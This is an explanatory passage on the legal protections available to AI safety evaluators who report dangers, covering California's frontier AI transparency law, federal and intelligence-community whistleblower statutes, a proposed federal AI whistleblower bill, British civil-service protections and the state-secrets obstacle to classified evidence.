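AI evaluators have some legal protection if they report a danger, but the protection depends on where they work and whose project it is. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, protects employees of major developers who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report a serious danger to a superior, the state's attorney general or federal authorities. The law covers risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over a billion dollars in damage, from a single incident.

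The law has a large exception for secret work, because its definition of catastrophic risk excludes risks from the federal government's lawful activities. An evaluator worried about the military's use of a model might have no protection under the main part of the law. The law also requires large developers to follow their published safety plans and protects employees who report violations, which may help when the problem began inside the company.

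Federal laws protect many employees of government contractors who report a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety, for example to an inspector general or a member of Congress. These laws don't cover work for intelligence agencies. A separate law protects those agencies' employees and contractors when they use approved channels, but the president is responsible for enforcing it. An evaluator would also have trouble showing that a danger was specific if there were no agreed limit. A company that broke the voluntary accord might not have broken any law.

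The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would protect AI workers nationwide and let them sue if the Labor Department did not resolve their complaints in time. It would help most with unclassified work. British law protects many civil servants who report dangers. This protection should cover AISI's staff, but it does not apply if making the report is itself a crime, as leaking secret information often is.

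A cleared evaluator could have a valid complaint and still be unable to prove it in public. If the evaluator's main evidence was a classified test result, the government could ask a judge to exclude it from a lawsuit as a state secret. Walter Tamosaitis avoided this problem at Hanford's waste plant because most of his evidence was unclassified.
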